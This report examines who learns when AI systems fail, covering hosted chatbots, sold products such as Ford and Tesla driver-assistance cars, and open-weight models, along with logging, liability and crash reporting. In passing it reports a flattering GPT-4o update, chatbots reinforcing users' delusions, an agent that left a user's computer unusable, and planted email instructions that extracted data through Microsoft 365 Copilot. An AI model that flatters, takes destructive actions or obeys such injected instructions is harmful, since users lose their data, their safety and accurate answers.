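# Who learns when an AI system fails: hosted services, sold products and open weights compared

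## Three ways to supply an AI system, and the steps by which a failure becomes known

An artificial intelligence (AI) system, such as a chatbot or the software that helps steer a car, can reach its users in three ways. The developer, the organisation that trained the model, can run it on its own or a cloud company's computers and answer requests over the internet. It can sell the system inside a device, or as installed software, for the buyer to run. Or it can publish the model's weights, the numbers produced by training that determine how the model responds, for anyone to download. This choice of deployment mode affects who sees the evidence when the system fails, which liability rules apply to the harm, and who can still fix the fault.

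### The modes and the parties

In a hosted service, a user types a request, or prompt, and the operator's machines send back an output. Businesses can send prompts from their own software through an application programming interface (API), and may show the outputs in their own interface and under their own brand. In both cases, every prompt and output passes through the operator's machines, so the operator can keep a copy if its contracts allow.

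When an AI system is sold as a product, such as a car with driver assistance or a hospital infusion pump with dosing software, it runs under the buyer's control. The maker learns what happens after the sale only if someone reports it or the device automatically sends back data, known as telemetry.

*Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) defines open-weight models as those whose weights the public can download. Anyone with a copy can run it on private machines, train it further on new data (fine-tuning), switch off the filters that came with it, and pass it on. The developer cannot monitor any of this centrally.

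An injury can involve up to six parties. The developer trains the model. A cloud host owns the computers it runs on, if the developer does not. An integrator builds the model into its own product or service, such as a records system for hospitals. A deployer, such as a hospital, uses that product in its work, and a user, such as a nurse, types the prompts. The injured third party has often never used the system. One organisation may fill several of these roles. For example, a hospital with a capable computing department can be integrator, host and deployer at once.

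In *Responsibility follows control* (dri.es), Dries Buytaert, the founder of the web-publishing project Drupal, sorts these parties by what each can decide. The developer controls training, testing and release. A repository such as Hugging Face, which distributes weights, controls what it displays about a model's origin and which checks it runs on the files. The product builder controls which data and tools the system can reach, which actions need a person's approval, and what gets logged. With open weights, therefore, whether any record exists may depend on a company the developer has never heard of. Casper and colleagues add that open-weight models tend to pass through many stages of modification and redistribution, often across national borders, which makes it harder to determine who is accountable.

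Many real arrangements mix these modes, and the most common mixture is probably an open-weight model that another firm runs as a hosted service. Li, He and colleagues (2026), in *When Is the Same Model Not the Same Service?*, looked at 29 such providers in the last quarter of 2025 and found that 24 offered at least one model from the Chinese developer DeepSeek. Models with the same name differed between providers in speed, in how much text they accepted, and in how they handled errors. A provider may also compress or otherwise alter a model before serving it. When an output is wrong, the cause may therefore lie in the published weights or in the provider's set-up, and the developer sees none of the traffic that might help identify which.

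A closed model can also run on a cloud company's machines, out of its developer's view. Amazon's cloud business, AWS, sells access to other companies' models through a service named Bedrock. For some of these models, AWS keeps prompts and outputs for up to 30 days, and according to AWS's *Data retention*, the model's developer does not receive them. Google will also install its closed Gemini models in a customer's own data centre. *New innovations in Google Distributed Cloud* (Sambi, 2026) describes one version as fully disconnected from outside networks and says the platform can log every call to the model. Those logs presumably stay in the building unless the customer hands them over. Who learns of a failure depends on whose machines run the model and who keeps the log, so this cloud product works much like a sold product.

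### Five steps from a failure to public knowledge

Here, a failure is behaviour of the system that causes harm or could have caused it, whether or not anyone notices. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) compares official and unofficial definitions and finds that the AI Incident Database, a public collection of cases, includes near misses, while the European Union's AI Act defines a "serious incident" mainly by harm that has already occurred. The narrower definition is easier to administer, but it leaves out cases such as a wrong dose that a pharmacist caught in time, which contains the same information about the fault as a wrong dose that harmed a patient.

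For anyone to learn from a failure, five things have to happen:

1. The system fails.
2. Someone notices.
3. Someone keeps a record.
4. The record reaches a person who can fix the fault.
5. People outside the firm find out.

The steps can happen in different orders. For example, the public may know of a fault before the engineers do if the developer first hears of it from a newspaper. Any step can also fail even when the others succeed.

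Operators of hosted services do not always detect failures automatically. Sidhu and colleagues cite an analysis of incidents in generative-AI cloud services that found 38.3% were reported by people, not automated monitors, even though the operators owned the machines and had every technical means of monitoring them. A wrong answer delivered fluently and promptly would probably trigger fewer alarms than a typical incident in that sample, because the server is working normally.

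The best figures for the later steps come from American hospitals, and they cover patient harm of every kind, not harm from AI specifically. The inspector general's office of the US health department (HHS OIG) checked whether hospitals' own reporting systems contained harm events that it had already identified among hospitalised Medicare patients, and *Hospitals Did Not Capture Half of Patient Harm Events* reports that half were missing. Becker's Hospital Review's *Hospitals miss 49% of patient harm events* gives some of the reasons. Hospitals found 20% of the missed events hard to distinguish from the patient's underlying disease, which is a failure to notice. Another 16% fell outside the hospital's criteria for a report (several hospitals required one only after serious injury or death), so staff could have noticed the harm and correctly not reported it. By the staff's own account, only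 8% of the missed events should have gone into the system.

The inspector general's office found that hospitals investigated few of the events they had captured and made improvements after fewer still. HHS OIG's *Hospitals Reported Few Captured Patient Harm Events to CMS and States* examines 94 captured events. Federal or state rules required hospitals to report 15 of them externally, and the hospitals reported 5. They voluntarily reported 7 of the other 79, for a total of 12 out of 94. Since half of all harm events never entered the hospitals' systems, roughly one harm event in sixteen was reported to anyone outside the hospital.

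Sidhu and colleagues also distinguish between detecting an incident and preserving its context, which includes the exact prompt, the model version, the settings and the tools the model could use. The hospital figures don't show this distinction. A chart entry that a patient received too much morphine is a good record of the harm but nearly useless to an engineer. AI failures usually require two records, one of the output and one of the injury, and different people hold them.

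### A tenfold dose in each mode

In an invented case, a nurse on a children's ward asks an AI assistant how much morphine to give a child who weighs 12 kilograms. The right answer is 1.2 milligrams, but the assistant drops the decimal point and returns 12 milligrams. The nurse gives the dose, the child's breathing slows, and the ward team reverses the drug in time.

Incredible Health's *2026 State of Nursing Report* (2026) found that 44% of US nurses used AI at work, up from 15% a year earlier, and that 32% of those users looked up drug or clinical references with it. EMARKETER's *Nurses' AI use surges, but training and time-savings lag as skepticism remains*, which covers the same survey of 2,240 nurses, puts the use of general chatbots such as ChatGPT at 65% and of healthcare-specific tools at 34%. The patient-safety organisation ECRI warns in *Misuse of AI chatbots tops annual list of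 health technology hazards* that regulators do not treat these chatbots as medical devices and that nobody has validated them for healthcare.

| Deployment mode | Who holds the prompt and output | Who knows the child was harmed | Who can connect the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hosted service | The developer or cloud host, for a limited time or not at all; the hospital, if its own software keeps a log | The nurse and the hospital | The nurse; the hospital, if it has a log or asks the operator in time |
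| Product sale | The hospital, on its own equipment; the maker, only through telemetry | The nurse and the hospital | The nurse; the hospital, if the product keeps a log |
| Open weights | Whoever runs the copy: hospital, integrator or cloud host | The nurse and the hospital | The nurse; the hospital; an integrator, if the hospital tells it |

The third column is the same in every row. The deployment mode determines which machines hold the prompt and output, but in every mode the developer learns of the injury only if someone passes on the news.

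Suppose first that the hospital uses a hosted service. How long the operator keeps the text depends on its policy and contracts. OpenAI's *Your data* describes monitoring logs that may contain prompts and responses and that the company keeps for up to 30 days by default; approved customers can have their content left out. According to Anthropic's *API and data retention*, the company does not keep API conversations by default, but it keeps those with its newest models for 30 days and may keep any that its automated safety systems flag for up to two years. Those systems look for misuse, so they would be unlikely to flag a polite question about morphine. If the hospital's inquiry begins in the sixth week, the developer may therefore have nothing left to examine. If the nurse asked on a personal phone, the hospital never had the text either, and the only copy may be in the nurse's own chat history.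 While its logs last, however, the developer can search them for similar answers to other customers once someone describes the fault.

With a product sale, the hospital may hold both the patient's chart and the device's log. It is well placed to match them, provided that the product keeps a log and someone reads it before the device overwrites it. But a hospital that sees one tenfold dose has good reason to blame the nurse. The pattern shows only across cases from several hospitals. The maker is the natural party to compare those cases, but it can do so only if the hospitals send in incident reports or the telemetry happens to include the doses.

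Now suppose a small software company downloads an open-weight model, fine-tunes it on drug references, and sells it to the hospital. The original developer has no log, and may not know that the company or the hospital exists. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) lists some indirect signals a developer can still collect, such as abuse of its comparable hosted systems and the behaviour of modified versions that others host publicly. These are better suited to spotting classes of misuse than an arithmetical slip on one ward. Running the model on a cloud host's machines does not necessarily create a record either. For example, AWS's *Amazon Bedrock abuse detection* provides for storing flagged traffic to OpenAI's closed models but exempts OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss models. Even a hospital with a complete log cannot easily tell whether the missing decimal point came from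 the original weights or the fine-tuning. One advantage of open weights at this stage is that anyone who kept the files can put the same question to the same model a year later, whereas a hosted model may have changed or been withdrawn.

### What the parents would have to prove

If the child's parents sue, their lawyers will work with a handful of legal ideas. Liability here means a duty to pay compensation.

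**Negligence** is liability for harm caused by a lack of reasonable care. The parents would have to show what a careful hospital or developer would have done, that this one did less, and that this caused the injury. They might argue that the hospital let staff rely on an unvalidated chatbot for doses, or that the developer never tested it on dose calculations. Such a claim depends heavily on what each defendant knew beforehand.

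Under **strict product liability**, the parents would not have to prove carelessness, only that the product was defective and that the defect caused the harm. A maker that had taken every reasonable precaution could still have to pay. The doctrine covers products, and US courts disagree on whether software is a product. Ryan Calo, a law professor at the University of Washington, says in Axios' *Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI* that courts are unlikely under current law to hold AI makers strictly liable, at least if the courts regard AI as socially useful. The same article notes that responsibility can be split among the model's maker, the cloud provider, and the company that customised the system or the user who gave it the task. Dividing responsibility is especially difficult when an open model runs on rented cloud machines.

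A **design defect** is a fault in a product's design, so it is present in every copy, unlike a mistake made in manufacturing a single unit. Most software faults are design defects. If the assistant mishandles decimal points because of how the developer built it, it does so for every hospital that runs the same version. Proving the defect usually requires showing that the design was unreasonably dangerous, often by pointing to a safer design the maker could have used, such as one with a check that blocks any dose outside the normal range for the child's weight.

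**Failure to warn** is liability for not telling users of a danger that the maker knew of or should have known of, so it matters legally whether incident reports reached the maker. If another hospital had written to the developer in March about a tenfold dose, and the developer had issued no warning before the child was injured in June, the parents would have a much stronger claim than if the June case were the first.

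**Discovery** is the stage of a US lawsuit in which each side must hand over relevant records. The parents' lawyers could demand the chart, the device log, the developer's test results and its internal messages about dosing errors. A company that expects a lawsuit generally has to stop deleting relevant material, but a log deleted under an ordinary 30-day policy before anyone complained is gone. If the model had open weights, the lawyers could get records of training and testing from its developer, but they would have to get the nurse's prompt from whoever ran the copy.

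## Hosted services: what the operator records and what it cannot see

The operator of a hosted service can keep a fuller record of its model's behaviour than a manufacturer can of a device it has already sold. But some customers' contracts forbid the operator from storing anything, and even a complete transcript rarely includes what the user did next.

### The path of a request

Software usually checks both the prompts sent to a hosted chatbot and its answers. Sidhu and colleagues describe several layers of automated checking. Fast classifiers (programs that sort text into categories such as self-harm or weapons) screen the prompt and the output while the user waits. Slower classifiers then recheck whatever the fast ones flagged. Other programs go through stored logs in batches, looking for failures that the fast classifiers cannot detect.

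The fast filters check whether text violates a policy, not whether the text is true, so the tenfold morphine dose would pass. They can also malfunction, letting harmful text through or blocking harmless prompts.

Log review can catch slower failures, such as a chatbot that encourages a user's delusion a little more each week, but only if someone looks for them. According to *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, a New York Times investigation reprinted by Khaleej Times, OpenAI's investigators at first searched for fraud, foreign influence operations and child exploitation material, but not for signs of self-harm or psychological distress, and the company did not see how common disturbing conversations had become.

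Human reviewers can pick up faults that nobody has written a classifier for. *Inside ‘Project Lily’* (Cox, 2026) reports that OpenAI is hiring hundreds of contractors to read real ChatGPT conversations and to rate and criticise the replies, partly to make the chatbot less inclined to flatter and agree. These contractors work on the general quality of answers. A separate, tiny group looks through millions of messages for disturbing content and cannot keep up, according to Pulitzer Center's *Inside the OpenAI Team Reading the Darkest Chats Too Late To Help*. Even if OpenAI hired more reviewers, they would need to know children's doses to spot a misplaced decimal point in one.

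The last source of information is the user, who can press a feedback button or write to the company. This works when the user recognises that the answer is bad. But Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan (2025), in *Incident Analysis for AI Agents*, point out that users may give good ratings to answers that are agreeable and wrong. They cite an April 2025 update to OpenAI's GPT-4o model that made it overly flattering. OpenAI suspected that several changes together caused this, including one meant to make better use of user feedback, so the feedback itself may have contributed to the fault.

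OpenAI had received an earlier warning of a related problem in written complaints. MIT Media Lab's *What OpenAI did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, which carries another part of the New York Times investigation, describes users emailing the company's executives in March 2025 about strange, revelatory conversations with the chatbot. The same month, researchers published troubling findings about heavy users. Safety researchers had the idea of suggesting breaks during very long sessions, but some colleagues thought the study was too small and poorly designed. The company adopted the idea only months later, after reports of severe effects on some users.

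### How often monitors notice first

*An Empirical Study of Production Incidents in Generative AI Cloud Services* (Chen, Yan and colleagues, 2025) found that people reported 38.3% of incidents in generative-AI cloud services, compared with 13.7% in other cloud services. The study used hundreds of thousands of incidents from Microsoft's internal records, covering June 2020 to February 2024, and an equal number from the company's other cloud services. "People" includes Microsoft's engineers as well as customers.

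Part of the difference is probably due to how new the services were. Of these services, 45.9% were still in development or preview, and engineers had adapted many of the monitors from older kinds of service. But the design of the monitors matters too. One that Chen and colleagues reproduce raises an alarm when more than 4% of calls to a service fail within an hour, but it counts a call as successful if the model promptly returns a wrong answer.

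A closer look at selected severe incidents with a documented cause found that 14.5% involved either bad content returned without an error or a malfunctioning content filter. Users often found these cases. Incidents reported by people also took longer to resolve than those raised by automated alarms, partly because alarms often include a link to a troubleshooting guide. Making the monitors more sensitive would add to the false alarms, which already made up 11.0% of their alarms about generative AI, compared with 3.8% for other services.

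A later study, *Enhancing reliability in AI inference services* (Ranganathan, Zhang and Wu, 2025), examined all 156 high-severity incidents on a Microsoft platform for running AI models between April and June 2025. Monitors caught 115 of them, or about 74%, before a customer complained. This does not show an improvement on the earlier figure of 62%, because the later study covers only high-severity incidents over three months on one platform.

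Readers can also learn little about wrong answers from the 74%. Ranganathan and colleagues list all 156 incidents under an HTTP error code, the number a server returns when a request goes wrong. Most were timeouts, crashes, overloads and similar faults. About five involved invalid output, for example from errors in encoding text. A wrong dose returned without an error code would not have entered the sample. Both studies measure how well Microsoft detects faults in its service, and neither counts injuries.

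### Estimates that only an operator can make

Operators can also search their logs for information about the users themselves. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations*, published in October 2025, estimates what share of users showed signs of serious distress in a given week. The last column of the table applies those rates to one billion people, because OpenAI's *Introducing MentalHealthBench* (2026) reports more than one billion weekly users in September 2026. The rates may well have changed by then.

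| Possible sign in conversations | Share of weekly users | Share of messages | Users per billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 0.01% | 700,000 |
| Suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 0.05%, including implicit signs and suicidal thoughts | 1.5 million |
| Heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 0.03% | 1.5 million |

No hospital, regulator or university could produce these figures without OpenAI's data. The figures are also uncertain, as OpenAI acknowledges, because the conditions are rare among users and even an accurate detector wrongly flags many people. Suppose a detector finds 90% of the users who are planning suicide and wrongly flags only 0.5% of everyone else. Among a million users at OpenAI's estimated rate, it would find 1,350 of the 1,500 real cases but wrongly flag about 5,000 other people, so nearly four in five flags would be false.

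The table counts people who seem to be in trouble, and many of them may have received a good reply. OpenAI did estimate that recent changes had cut the rate of unsatisfactory replies in conversations about suicide and self-harm by 65%. But it did not publish the rate in ordinary use before or after the changes, so readers cannot work out how many bad replies remained. Replies are also difficult to judge, and the clinicians who rated them for OpenAI agreed with one another only 71% to 77% of the time.

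Outside researchers can test a model's behaviour, but they depend on operators for information about how people use it. In August 2026 the research organisation Transluce published an evaluation based on more than 50,000 simulated conversations between users in crisis and 77 versions of AI models. OpenAI and Anthropic gave Transluce anonymised information about real conversations to make the simulations more realistic. In the evaluation, newer models responded much better to obvious crises but still sometimes struggled with role-play and creative writing about suicide. The evaluation cannot show how many real users had such a conversation, or what happened to them.

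### After the conversation ends

Sophie Rottenberg, a 29-year-old health policy analyst, confided suicidal thoughts to ChatGPT and later died. NPR's *She told no one about her agony except ChatGPT* (2026) reports that she had not told her therapist, her parents or her best friend. The service had a warning that the people around her lacked. But if an account goes quiet after such a conversation, the operator cannot tell from that silence alone whether the user has died or feels better and no longer needs to talk.

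An operator can try to close this gap by contacting someone. OpenAI has a system meant to alert parents when a teenager may be at risk of suicide, but *ChatGPT's teen suicide safeguards failed to alert parents* (Chakarian, 2026) covers a report that found the system had failed to do so. Detecting a danger is a separate task from delivering the warning, and an operator's internal figures may cover only detection.

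The gap is wider when the injured person never used the service. The nurse, not the child, typed the question about morphine, and may have closed the chat before giving the dose. Sidhu and colleagues note that some harms, especially ones spread thinly over many people, are detected only if those affected come forward. They may go to the police or a newspaper, and the operator may learn of the problem from there.

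AI agents, which carry out tasks such as sending email or editing files, leave evidence in more places. Ezell and colleagues argue that investigators need logs of an agent's actions, details of the tools it used and, where available, its chain of thought (the reasoning the model writes out before it acts). In one of their examples, an agent with access to a user's computer made changes that left the machine unusable. The operator might have a record of the commands, but the evidence of the damage is on the user's computer. In another example, security testers planted instructions in an email and used them to extract sensitive data through Microsoft's 365 Copilot agent without the user's knowledge, so the user would have had no reason to complain.

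### Contracts that leave the developer without a record

Hospitals, banks and law firms often have good reasons not to let another company store their confidential text. OpenAI and Anthropic do not store API traffic for some of them.

Under a no-retention contract, a filter can still block a request when it arrives, because the operator's machines have to read a prompt to answer it. The operator cannot do anything that needs a stored copy, including batch analysis, human review and investigating later complaints. If the contract allows, it could keep only counts of flagged requests. Engineers might see from these counts that something changed in a given month, but they could not see what the model had told anyone.

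The contract restricts only the operator, so the customer can still keep its own log, but the developer then depends on the customer to notice the error and share the text. This is awkward for safety because the customers with the strongest reasons to refuse storage often use the model for work where a mistake can do serious harm.

Resale through a cloud company can keep a model's logs from the people best able to use them. For some models on Bedrock, AWS keeps logs that the developer never receives. AWS could therefore hold several examples of the same dosing error from a model it didn't train, while the developer's engineers, who could look for the cause, have none. Sidhu and colleagues conclude that no single organisation can see all the signs of harm, because cloud providers, business customers and the developer each hold some of them.

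If the developer also sells the model directly, it can still look among its own customers, where the same fault will probably appear. This works poorly when the cloud company's set-up causes the fault, or when nearly all the hospitals buy through the cloud and the direct customers are mostly programmers.

### The privacy objection to fuller logs

Longer storage and more human reading would help operators find failures, but many users do not expect either. One person who works with the prompts told Cox that users would not imagine a contractor analysing their conversations. The contractors do not see usernames, and OpenAI tries to remove personal information first, but it accepts that sensitive details can get through. *Hundreds of contractors are reportedly reading real ChatGPT conversations* (Constantin, 2026) adds that reviewers can see a summary of what ChatGPT remembers about the user,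 which sometimes includes past chatbot use and where the user may live.

Later in September 2026, two ChatGPT users filed a proposed class action, a lawsuit on behalf of everyone in the same position. Law360's *OpenAI Users Say 'Strangers' Review Millions Of Private Chats* summarises their allegation that OpenAI misled users about how private their chats were, while people at outside companies reviewed millions of them without consent.

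Part of this dispute is about whether users are told, and an operator could settle that part by telling them plainly. The European Union's highest court ruled in September 2025, in *EDPS v SRB*, that an organisation collecting personal data must inform people before it passes the data on. Constantin argues that OpenAI therefore had to tell users this when it collected their chats, whether or not a contractor could identify them. Google already tells users of its Gemini chatbot that humans review some saved chats, and Anthropic says it uses human review for people who switch the setting on.

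However, telling users that a stranger may read their conversations can make them harder to protect. A user who knows this might not mention suicidal thoughts, and people who agree to review may differ from those who refuse. The operator would then have a more legitimate sample but learn less from it about the users at greatest risk.

The other part of the objection is to the log itself, however clearly the operator discloses it. A thief could steal stored conversations, and a court could order their release. Removing names gives incomplete protection. Sidhu and colleagues cite research showing that people can sometimes be identified from supposedly anonymous data. Operators can limit the exposure by extending retention only for flagged conversations, as Anthropic does. This seems a reasonable compromise for chats about weapons or self-harm, but it does little to preserve a record of unflagged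 errors such as the morphine dose.

### Chat logs as evidence in court

The largest dispute over keeping logs came from a copyright case that The New York Times brought against OpenAI in 2023, alleging that the company had trained its models on the newspaper's articles and that ChatGPT could reproduce them. ChatGPT's past outputs were potential evidence, so in May 2025 a federal magistrate judge ordered OpenAI to preserve output logs that it would ordinarily have deleted, including conversations that users had deleted themselves. OpenAI objected that this overrode its privacy commitments. Its duty to keep new logs under the order ended that September, and the court later ordered it to hand over a sample of 20 million conversations with identifying details removed.

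The order did not apply to API customers with no-retention agreements, whose text OpenAI had never stored. For other users, evidence of a failure could survive because of an unrelated lawsuit. If a user deleted a conversation about a drug dose in June 2025, OpenAI might still have had it in October, whereas a conversation deleted a year earlier would normally have been gone within weeks.

Logs matter more directly in the case of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old from southern California who died by suicide in April 2025. According to PolitiFact, which quotes transcripts supplied by his family, he started using ChatGPT for homework in September 2024 and later began confiding in it. In one message he called the chatbot his only friend. Because the family had the transcripts, they could show what the model had said without first obtaining records from OpenAI.

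His parents' complaint also alleges that OpenAI's moderation system flagged 377 of Adam's messages for self-harm content. The transcript is evidence of how the model behaved, but negligence and failure to warn also depend on what the company knew or should have known, and the flags are relevant to that. OpenAI can answer that a score calculated by a program is different from a warning that an employee has read. Such cases also raise the separate question of whether ChatGPT is legally a product.

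Prosecutors and state governments use the same kind of record. Particle.news' *OpenAI Faces New Scrutiny Over Missed Police Alerts Tied to Violent ChatGPT* reports that prosecutors in Tampa quoted a murder suspect's chats in charging documents, and that Florida's attorney general opened a criminal investigation of OpenAI over a university shooting. The Florida Attorney General's *Complaint* (2026) began a civil case against the company and its chief executive, Sam Altman, in June. Associated Press' *OpenAI hit with multistate probe into possible user harm* (2026) reports that several states also subpoenaed OpenAI that month in an inquiry into user safety.

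Before the February 2026 mass shooting in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, OpenAI's moderation tools flagged the suspect's chats describing gun violence, and the company considered reporting them, according to AInauten's *OpenAI debated calling police about suspected Canadian shooter’s chats*. It decided not to involve the police. Canada's AI minister, Evan Solomon, called this "very disturbing" and summoned OpenAI's safety team to Ottawa, according to Gadget Review's *Did OpenAI Staff Know About Mass Shooter’s Plans?*. Families of the victims have since taken legal action.

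Particle.news also reports that OpenAI staff internally urged the company to notify police about violent conversations, and that its leaders did not always do so. That decision looks easier after a shooting than it would have before one. Many people write about violence for fiction, out of anger or from curiosity and never hurt anyone, and reporting all of them would expose many harmless users to the police. To judge whether OpenAI set its threshold for reporting too high, an outsider would need to know how many similar conversations its staff had reviewed and how many of those users went on to harm someone. OpenAI can count the conversations, but it would need police or court records to find out what the users did.

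## Sold products: what car makers learn about driver-assistance crashes

A car maker may at first have no record of a crash or of how its driver-assistance system behaved, whereas a chatbot's operator usually has a record of the conversation, though not of its outcome.

### How news of a failure reaches the maker

Telemetry is the quickest way for a car maker to learn of a crash. A car with a mobile connection can message its maker within minutes of an airbag deployment, if the maker designed it to. The other routes depend on people. Dealers send in warranty claims when a part breaks, but software that fails to brake for a stationary car leaves no broken part to claim for. Owners can complain to the maker or the regulator if they survived and realise the software was steering. Police officers attend serious crashes but often cannot tell whether the system was on. Lawsuits tend to arrive months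 or years later, and the maker may already have learned of the crash from the press.

Driver-assistance cars are a good case for comparing these routes because US makers must report certain crashes to the regulator and state how they learned of each one. Most of these cars have "Level 2" systems, such as Tesla's Autopilot and Ford's BlueCruise, which steer and control speed while the driver watches the road. Automated driving systems (Levels 3 to 5) perform the whole driving task, at least in some conditions.

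The regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), already received "early warning" reports from makers before 2021. Its *Information Collection Request Supporting Statements* explains why these were of little use for the new systems. Makers sent them only once a quarter, reported a death only if someone had already made a claim or alleged a defect, and did not identify which cars had driver assistance.

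### The Standing General Order

NHTSA therefore issued a Standing General Order in June 2021. It binds only the manufacturers and operators it names (106 in 2026), not owners or independent dealers. The current version, NHTSA's *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025), took effect on 16 June 2025. It covers crashes on public roads in which the system was on at any time from 30 seconds before the crash until the crash ended, so a maker cannot leave out a crash just because the software handed control back to the driver a second before impact.

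| Result of the crash | Level 2 driver assistance | Automated driving system |
|---|---|---|
| Death, hospital treatment, airbag deployment, or a collision with a pedestrian, cyclist or other vulnerable road user | Report within five days | Report within five days |
| A vehicle needs towing, with none of the above | No report | Report within five days |
| Property damage only | No report | Report by the 15th of the next month if damage probably exceeds $1,000, or if the automated car hit something or was the only vehicle involved |

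The deadlines run from the day the company receives "notice" of the crash, not the day of the crash. NHTSA defines notice broadly, as information from any source and in any form, including vehicle data, media reports, customer complaints and lawsuits. Even an unverified allegation counts. A company that reports late or untruthfully can be fined up to $27,874 per violation per day, with a maximum of about $139 million for a related series of violations. But it faces no penalty for failing to look for crashes it has no notice of. NHTSA's *Standing General Order on Crash Reporting* also requires a company to update its report if it later receives new facts, but doesn't require it to gather them.

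The third amendment gave companies five days instead of one to report the most serious crashes. NHTSA made this change because the one-day deadline forced companies to keep staff available at weekends and holidays, while the agency often did not begin its own follow-up for several days. The amendment also ended the requirement to report Level 2 crashes in which towing was the only trigger, and it removed most duplicate reports of the same crash. Any fall in Level 2 reports after June 2025 may therefore be partly due to the new rules.

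The order runs until April 2028. In May 2026 NHTSA asked the White House budget office to reinstate its approval for collecting the reports for another three years. In the notice announcing that request, *Agency Information Collection Activities* (2026), NHTSA kept the order unchanged despite commenters' proposals and said it was planning to make the order a permanent regulation.

NHTSA publishes the reports monthly, but companies can ask it to withhold three items as confidential, including the written account of the crash. The American consumer organisation Consumer Reports (2026) objected that outsiders often need this account to understand what happened. Without it, a reader may learn that a car hit a stationary vehicle in Texas with its driver-assistance system on, but not what the system did in the seconds before the crash.

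### Two fatal crashes that Ford heard about late

On 24 February 2024, a Ford Mustang Mach-E travelling at about 75 miles per hour in San Antonio, Texas, hit a stationary Honda, whose driver died. Eight days later another Mach-E hit two stopped cars in Philadelphia, and both of their drivers died. Both Fords were in BlueCruise's hands-free mode. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates crashes but cannot make rules, examined both crashes in *Fatal Crashes Between Vehicles Operating in Hands-Free Partial Automation Mode* (2026).

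Ford learned of the San Antonio crash nearly two weeks after it happened, from a post on an online forum that its staff monitored. It learned of the Philadelphia crash, which killed two people, about a month after it happened, when NTSB investigators asked about it. Ford then informed NHTSA, as the order required. The deadline ran from the day Ford found out, so its report on the Philadelphia crash could reach the regulator a month after the crash and still be on time.

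Both cars had been sending data to Ford. One programme recorded speed and BlueCruise's status every second and sent the data in batches, but its record stopped five and a half minutes before the San Antonio crash and contained nothing from the Philadelphia trip. A second programme sent a short message whenever the driver-monitoring system's status changed, for example when it warned the driver to look at the road. Each car's last message came shortly before its crash, 6 seconds before in San Antonio and 23 seconds before in Philadelphia. Neither programme transmitted airbag deployments, because Ford had designed them to evaluate BlueCruise rather than find crashes. Drivers had to agree to share data when they first activated BlueCruise, but owners could later opt out and keep using it.

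The evidence stored in the cars was also incomplete. The main BlueCruise module in the San Antonio car recorded nothing of the crash. Ford suggested a loss of electrical power, although police footage showed the car's hazard lights still flashing afterwards. Investigators needed Ford's help to extract what other modules had recorded. Without that help, NTSB says, neither its staff nor the police could have established that BlueCruise was on. US rules for crash recorders do not require any data on Level 2 systems, and in 2025 NHTSA dropped a plan to consider requiring some. Since July 2024, the European Union has required all new passenger cars to record the state of their accident-avoidance systems for the 30 seconds before a crash.

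Ford told CNN, in a story carried by KVIA, that the investigation had found "no quality defects or equipment failures in BlueCruise". The drivers contributed to both crashes. One was looking repeatedly at a screen, and the other had been drinking. But NTSB also found a weakness in the monitoring system, which restarted its countdown to a warning after even a very brief glance at the road. In the last five seconds before the San Antonio crash, the driver looked ahead for one second in total, and the system classified him as attentive. An engineer could find this design problem by studying the crash, but would first have to know that the crash had happened.

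These two cases fit a wider pattern in Ford's reports. The company reported 35 Level 2 crashes between July 2021 and December 2025, and NTSB lists how it learned of them:

| How Ford learned of the crash | Reports |
|---|---|
| The driver or the driver's representative | 16 |
| A complaint to NHTSA | 2 |
| Telemetry | 2 |
| An NTSB inquiry | 1 |
| Ford's search of social media | 1 |
| Another developer of automated driving | 1 |
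| Ford's own test operation | 1 |
| Not stated | 11 |

Even the two telemetry cases are weak evidence that Ford could detect customers' crashes this way. One involved a system Ford was still developing. In the other, according to the written account, the driver reported the crash.

### Why Tesla accounts for most of the reports

Over the same period Tesla reported 2,439 crashes, about 85% of the Level 2 total. The next two makers reported 99 and 60, and nine reported fewer than ten each. A lack of equipped cars can explain few of these gaps. NTSB cites a study of makers representing 80% of the US passenger fleet, which found that 54% of their 2023 models had the lane-centring needed for Level 2. The study did not include Tesla.

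The main difference is probably how the companies find out about crashes. Tesla gave telemetry as the source for 83% of its reports, compared with about a quarter for the other makers combined. Removing the reports Tesla attributed to telemetry leaves it with about 415. Tesla would have learned of more crashes than that without telemetry, since owners or lawyers would eventually have told it about some of the others.

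Tesla would still have the most reports, by a factor of four. Its customers may use driver assistance more, the press may follow its crashes more closely, or its system may crash more often. The reports alone are not enough to tell these explanations apart. The NTSB concludes that the database probably misses some Level 2 crashes and the factors that contribute to them.

NHTSA's *Summary Report* (2022) covered the first 392 reported Level 2 crashes and named telemetry and customers' complaints or claims as the most common sources of crash information. It cautioned that a maker with better data could report more crashes because it knew of more. The agency's current guidance adds that most Level 2 cars are privately owned, so the maker may not know of a crash unless the owner gets in touch.

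Even good telemetry leaves gaps in what the maker knows about each crash. In the 2022 figures, companies stated how badly anyone was hurt in only 98 of the 392 crashes. A car can transmit data showing that its airbag deployed, but not what injuries a hospital later finds. As with the morphine overdose, different parties initially hold the record of the system and the record of the injury.

### Tesla's late reports

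A car maker can have data on a crash and still report it late. In 2025 NHTSA opened an audit of Tesla after noticing that the company had reported some crashes several months or more after they happened. In a letter of 25 September, *Information Request ID AQ25002-01* (2025), NHTSA listed more than 120 such reports and asked when Tesla had first received notice of each crash. It also asked about possible faults in the cars' communication modules and about customers' claims of crashes that Tesla might never have reported.

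When NHTSA revised the letter on 10 October, it understood that some of the data sources Tesla used to find reportable crashes had missed them, and that Tesla was reviewing its older data. Some late reports listed their source as "Internal Data Process Review", and others listed an engineering review or an employee's spoken notification. In these cases the car may have sent the evidence long before anyone at Tesla recognised that there was a crash to report. It is unclear when notice begins in such a case, because the order counts information received electronically but does not specify whether a person must have read it.

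In the revised letter, NHTSA also asked what Tesla does when a complaint or lawsuit alleges a crash that its telemetry does not confirm. Under the order, the allegation alone can require a report. A company that trusts its telemetry may be tempted to dismiss a customer who contradicts it, even when the customer is right and a module has failed. NHTSA also asked why Tesla had not reported a crash that killed four people, citing a newspaper article about the crash.

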